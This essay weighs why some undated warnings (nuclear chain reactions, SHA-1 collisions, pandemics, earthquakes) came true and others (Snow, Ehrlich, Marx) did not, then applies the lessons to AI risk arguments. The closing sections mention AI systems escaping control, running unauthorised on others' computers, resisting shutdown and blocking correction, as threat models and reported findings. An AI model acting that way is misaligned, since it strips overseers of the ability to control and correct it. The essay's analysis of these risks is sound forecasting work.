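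Suppose people issue a thousand undated warnings in a century and twenty come true. If later writers remember 90% of those twenty but only 5% of the others, they will know of 18 successes and 49 failures. Warnings will then seem to come true 27% of the time, when the real figure is 2%. Waiting makes the bias worse, since an undated warning can come true at any time and has no deadline after which it counts as a failure.

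People remember sceptics just as selectively. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes a guess from a 1903 New York Times article that inventors might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Hardly anyone quotes the sceptics who correctly said that perpetual motion machines would never work.

A few famous cases therefore can't show how often undated predictions come true, but they may show what the successes had in common if we ask the same questions about successes and failures. Had anyone measured the mechanism, or only described it? Did the pressure towards the event build up? Could people remove the cause? Did the forecasters also predict earlier stages, and did those stages happen?

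### Two predictions about nuclear weapons

In 1933 Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom. After 80 doublings, which would take less than a millionth of a second, the reaction would reach about 10^24 atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. But he didn't know which element would behave like this. He tried several without success, and in December 1938 he suggested that the British navy withdraw his patent, which it was keeping secret. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

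The possibility of a bomb then depended largely on how many neutrons each split atom released. A physicist writing in Physics Today (1978) remembered that many of his colleagues had hoped the number would be too low. By the spring of 1939, a team in Paris and another in New York that included Szilard had found that it was high enough for a chain reaction.

Szilard then helped write the letter that Albert Einstein signed that August. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt it was "almost certain" that scientists could soon start a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. He called powerful bombs "much less certain" and thought they might be too heavy for aircraft. Enrico Fermi's team started the first chain reaction in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

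Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Szilard foresaw the technology without knowing the date. But he and Einstein were confident about the chain reaction because physicists had measured the number it depended on. They were less confident about the bomb, which also depended on engineering that nobody had tried.

The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow was much more confident in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech from December 1960. He said scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough countries made enough nuclear weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He expected that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten.

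China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since Snow spoke. The conventional explosives in several American hydrogen bombs did go off when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, though Snow clearly meant something worse.

His statistical argument needed the number of nuclear weapons and the chance that each would explode in a given year, but he had only the first. The world had about 30,000 nuclear weapons on average during the 1960s, or 300,000 weapon-years over the decade. For an explosion to be 99% certain, each weapon needed at least a 1 in 65,000 chance of exploding each year. If the chance was one in ten million, the risk for the decade was only 3%. Nobody had measured this chance, and engineers were working to reduce it.

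Snow's undated claim that some weapons will eventually explode may still come true. After sixty-six years without an explosion, a constant risk above 4.5% a year is hard to believe. But if the risk were 1% a year, there would have been about an even chance of no explosion in that time.

### How cryptographers broke SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The American standards agency NIST published SHA-1, a hash function with 160-bit fingerprints, in 1995. When people sign a document digitally, their computer signs the document's fingerprint. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the harmful one.

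Collisions had to exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. The only uncertainty was how much computing it would take to find one. Without a shortcut, finding one would take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that needed 2^69 attempts, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many for anyone to carry out.

SHA-1 scrambles its input in 80 steps. In *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) recount how researchers then practised on weakened versions with fewer steps.

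| Version of SHA-1 | Computing needed for a collision |
|---|---|
| 64 steps | 2^35 |
| 70 steps | 2^44 |
| 73 steps | 2^50.7 |
| 75 steps | 2^57.7 |
| All 80 steps (2017) | 2^63.1 |

In 2012 the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that a collision for full SHA-1 would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. In 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin broke the function's inner part in ten days on 64 graphics processors (*Freestart collision for full SHA-1*). They estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, already less than Schneier had expected for 2018. In February 2017 Stevens and colleagues published a full collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

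This prediction was safe because it would have come true even if nobody had found a better attack. Schneier's figures imply that the price of computing halved every eighteen months. He assumed an attack that needed 2^61 calculations, while Wang's needed 256 times as many. If nobody had ever improved on Wang's attack, the price would have had to halve eight more times to make up the difference, which would have delayed the collision by about twelve years.

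Institutions didn't need to know when SHA-1 would be broken to start replacing it. If replacing a hash function takes ten years, and signatures have to remain trustworthy for another five, the work should start as soon as an attack within fifteen years looks plausible. NIST advised against SHA-1 in 2011, six years before the collision. After the 2015 cost estimate, the companies that issue security certificates for websites dropped a proposal to extend its use. Still, Stevens and colleagues found SHA-1 in wide use in 2017, including in up to 10% of credit card payment systems. NIST's deadline for phasing it out completely is the end of 2030.

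### Expecting a pandemic

In 2002 and 2003, SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 700. Researchers found similar coronaviruses in horseshoe bats, and Wang, Shi and colleagues warned in *Review of Bats and SARS* (2006) that coronaviruses from bats could cause future outbreaks, but didn't say when. *The Origin of COVID-19 and Why It Matters* (2020) quotes scientists who in 2007 called these viruses "a time bomb", also without giving a date, and criticizes governments for doing little in response.

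Others estimated how often pandemics happen. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (2005) counted three influenza pandemics in a century and took the rate to be one every 33 years, or 3% a year. In 2017 Nita Madhav, of the risk-modelling company Metabiota, and her colleagues simulated many possible pandemics and estimated a 1% chance each year of an influenza pandemic that would kill nearly six million people or more.

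Estimates for the worst pandemics varied far more. Madhav put the yearly chance of influenza matching the death rate of 1918 at less than 0.02%. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) cited an estimate of 0.5% to 1% for an outbreak on the 1918 scale, at least 25 times higher. Some of the difference may come from how each group defined the event, but there was also very little data to show which estimate was closer.

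COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019 and killed at least seven million people. The warnings about bat coronaviruses had been right about the kind of virus, while Madhav had expected influenza to be the main danger. The timing is only weak evidence about the rate. A pandemic of this size had about a 3% chance of starting within three years if the rate was 1% a year, and about 9% if the rate was 3%, so its arrival favours the higher rate by about 3 to 1.

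Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023) that the yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 is 2% to 3%. This figure covers coronaviruses as well as influenza. They also object to treating pandemics as "inevitable and unpredictable", because governments then can't compare them with other risks and tend to neglect them between emergencies.

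### Famine and the fall of capitalism

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed a few million. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing, and it has since more than doubled. But he had no good measure of how much food farmers could grow, and new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew.

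The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he offered to bet that any raw materials his opponents chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

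The bet was a better test than most, because both sides agreed on the terms beforehand. But metal prices swing widely, and Ehrlich would have won in many other decades, so the result provides fairly weak evidence about scarcity in general and hardly any about famine. The harvests are much better evidence against him.

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that competition would concentrate wealth in fewer and fewer hands while workers grew poorer, until they rose up and took over the economy. He gave no date, but his argument was structural and included earlier stages that people could check. Companies did become larger. But real wages in Britain nearly doubled in the second half of the nineteenth century, and the first lasting communist revolution came in Russia, one of the least industrialised countries in Europe.

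Popper thought Marx had mistaken a trend for a law. A law describes what always happens under certain conditions, while a trend is only what has happened so far, and it can end when the conditions change. To predict that a trend will continue, we have to know which conditions it depends on and why they will last. Popper's example was population growth, which he said could change within a decade even after continuing for centuries. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, around the time Ehrlich was writing, and is now below 1%.

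According to Popper, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is nearly isolated and keeps repeating itself, which isn't true of societies. Marx described early factories accurately, but he treated workers' lack of protections as a permanent feature of capitalism. Workers then won the vote, formed unions and pressed governments to limit working hours.

### Warnings that change the outcome

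Fear of some of these events may have helped prevent them. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, largely to draw workers away from socialism. If Marx's followers frightened governments into reforms that made revolution less likely, his prediction contributed to its own failure.

Snow said nuclear disaster was certain only if there was no agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground, so his prediction didn't strictly fail. But the treaty didn't slow the arms race much, and the number of weapons roughly doubled in the 1960s. Better locks on the weapons and the small number of new nuclear states probably did more to prevent disaster. Widespread fear of nuclear war contributed much to both, though a single speech could not have.

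Ehrlich has a weaker claim to have prevented the famines he predicted. Plant breeders in Mexico had begun developing the new wheat in the 1940s, and Indian farmers were already planting it when his book came out.

Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked, so this claim needs evidence too. One kind of evidence is a similar case in which people acted too late. MD5, an older hash function, had known weaknesses by the mid-1990s, but the software industry kept using it. Wang produced collisions in 2004, and in 2008 researchers used the weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate secure websites. In 2012 investigators found that spies had used a forged MD5 signature to disguise their "Flame" malware as a Windows update. No comparable attack using SHA-1 is publicly known, so the warnings about SHA-1 probably prevented much of the harm, even though they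 could not prevent a collision.

A warning can also help to bring about what it predicts. Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so made it come true. Einstein and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt partly because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, and the United States built one with the help of the programme their letter encouraged. Szilard's success is therefore not a clean test of whether he could foresee events he had no part in.

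### Earthquakes

Earthquakes fall between the successes and the failures, because geologists are sure that large ones will happen but have a poor record of saying when. Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap of 22 years pointed to 1988 for the next one. In 1985, William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that it would come within five years of that date, according to *Comparison with the forecast* by CISN, California's earthquake monitoring network.

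They chose such a narrow window because they thought a smaller earthquake nearby had set off the 1934 one early. If it had come in 1944, when they thought it was due, the gaps between earthquakes would have been nearly regular, at 24, 20, 21, 22 and 22 years. But 1993 passed without the predicted earthquake, which came in September 2004. It was about the predicted size and broke the same stretch of the fault, though in the opposite direction from the previous three.

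CISN notes that the 2004 Parkfield earthquake was not late by newer models, which allow for more irregular gaps between earthquakes. This is partly because those models now include the 38-year wait itself. That wait was more than two standard deviations above the average of the five earlier gaps. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judge that the forecast failed. They add that an earthquake like the one in 2004 was reasonably likely by chance, and that newer versions of the theory are harder to refute because they have more adjustable numbers.

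By 2004 scientists had surrounded the fault with instruments to catch any warning signs. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reported no obvious ones and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict earthquakes over the short term.

Official earthquake forecasts now give probabilities over several decades. The US Geological Survey's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) quotes one of the forecast's authors calling big earthquakes "inevitable", but it also estimates how often they will happen. California should have an earthquake of around magnitude 6.7 every 6.3 years on average, and it has a 7% chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within thirty years. At a constant rate, that 7% implies an average wait of about 400 years.

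Even a forecast with a stated probability and deadline is hard to test in one place. *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026) cites a 2007 forecast that gave the San Francisco Bay area a 63% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake within thirty years. If the risk is constant, the chance of having no such earthquake in the first nineteen years is 53%, so we would learn little about the forecast's accuracy whether or not one happened in that time.

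Seismologists get around this by testing many forecasts of smaller earthquakes. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017) explain the rules in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*. Forecasters submit their numbers before the test period begins and can't change them, and an independent source supplies the earthquake records. Testing a model built later does not count as rigorous, even if the model uses only data from before the test period, because knowing what happened may have influenced its maker.

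Several models that had predicted the right number of earthquakes for 2006 to 2010 predicted too many for the next five years. The official models passed in both periods, but in the second, a simpler model based on where small earthquakes had happened did better.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored 51,625 forecasts, each for a single day between 2007 and 2018. California had 597 earthquakes above about magnitude 4 in that time. One model forecast 254 earthquakes for the years it ran, and 246 occurred. Of the 21 main models, 20 passed a test of the total number of earthquakes, but only two passed a stricter version that makes no allowance for clustering. Every model forecast too few earthquakes for the days when four of the largest sequences began.

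These tests can also show that a theory of an event's timing is wrong without casting doubt on the event. Biasi and Scharer (2019), in *The current unlikely earthquake hiatus at California's transform boundary paleoseismic sites*, found that no earthquake had broken the ground at key sites on California's main faults for a hundred years, a gap with about a 0.3% chance under the usual models. Biasi and Scharer (2022), in *Physical models for the California transform fault system rupture hiatus*, put the chance at 0.3% to 3.5%. They concluded that the models were probably missing something, not that the danger had passed, because satellites show that the two sides of the plate boundary are still moving past each other by about five centimetres a year.

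### Could forecasts about AI take this form?

Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control could forecast, for example, the chance that within twelve months an AI agent will run for a week on computers whose owners haven't authorised it. Several groups could submit probabilities for a few dozen such events every year, and an independent body could record what happened. After five years, we might know whether people who believe in instrumental convergence forecast these events better than people who don't. So far, both sides have mostly explained events after they happened, and earthquake researchers would not accept that as a test.

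Estimating the probability of catastrophe from these smaller failures would be much harder. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Based on Bayona and colleagues' 597 earthquakes in eleven years, we would therefore expect one of about magnitude 7 or more roughly every 18 years, and California did have a magnitude 7.2 in 2010. Nobody has found a similar rule that connects an AI escaping from a test to one taking control of a country. AI systems also change every few months, while the San Andreas fault has behaved in much the same way for thousands of years.

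Forecasters who can't agree on a theory can at least publish an estimate from each. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), describes a government committee that did this for a huge earthquake expected off Japan's southern coast. One model gave a probability of 60% to 90% or more within thirty years, and another gave 20% to 50%. The committee couldn't say which model was scientifically better, but both put the earthquake in its highest danger category, so the advice to prepare stayed the same. For AI, the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and a government might reasonably act on one and ignore the other.

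### The four questions and the two AI arguments

| Prediction | Had anyone measured the mechanism? | Did pressure build up? | Could people remove the cause? | Did predicted earlier stages happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (came true) | Yes, for the chain reaction | Yes, as physics advanced | Hardly, in wartime | Yes |
| SHA-1 collision (came true) | Yes | Yes, as computing got cheaper | No | Yes |
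| Pandemic (came true) | Partly | Somewhat, with more travel | Only partly | Yes, in smaller outbreaks |
| Large earthquakes (keep happening) | Yes | Yes | No | No reliable ones |
| Nuclear explosion by 1970 (failed) | No | Yes, in the number of weapons | Partly | Partly |
| Mass famine in the 1970s (failed) | Only population growth | No, harvests grew faster | Yes | No |
| Fall of capitalism (hasn't happened) | No | Not as Marx expected | Yes | Mostly not |

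The successes differ from the failures most clearly in whether people could remove the cause. Measurement seems to matter too, since Snow and Ehrlich each knew one important number and guessed another. Both were right that some pressure would build up, so that alone isn't enough to make a prediction come true. Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, especially since anyone filling in the table already knows the outcomes.

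The instrumental convergence argument is strongest on the question about pressure. AI systems are becoming more capable and people are letting them do more by themselves, much as computing kept getting cheaper while SHA-1 was in use. But a more capable system poses the predicted danger only if it also tends to seek power strongly enough to take it from people, and nobody has shown that this tendency grows with capability. Some of the predicted earlier stages have appeared, including resistance to shutdown, though much of that resistance vanished when researchers gave clearer instructions. Nobody knows how far today's failures are from a permanent loss of control, whereas cryptographers knew they had broken 75 of SHA-1's 80 steps.

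Before 1939, Szilard had a convincing account of how a chain reaction would work, but no one had measured the number that determined whether one would happen. The argument about AI is at roughly the same stage. The closest equivalent to that number might be how much more often AI systems try to gain power as their chance of success rises, in situations where they don't suspect a test. Researchers could measure this, but it would be a less reliable guide than a physical constant because each new training method might change it.

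People could also remove the cause, by training AI systems differently, limiting what they can do or not building the most powerful ones. This makes the argument more like predictions of famine than predictions of earthquakes. But farmers could keep improving their crops after a bad harvest, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful AI to prevent any further correction. If they are right, people can remove the cause only before such a system exists.

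The competitive pressure argument looks more like Marx's. It rests on real incentives, and the events of 2026 suggest those incentives affect how careful developers are. But the pressure can fall as well as rise, and governments can change the incentives, as they did with factory work and, more slowly, with corporate tax. The argument would be as strong as the prediction about SHA-1 only if someone showed that developers will keep racing even after voters, courts and the developers themselves have seen the damage. Marx's critics could point to decades of reform before any revolution came, but AI may not allow that much time.
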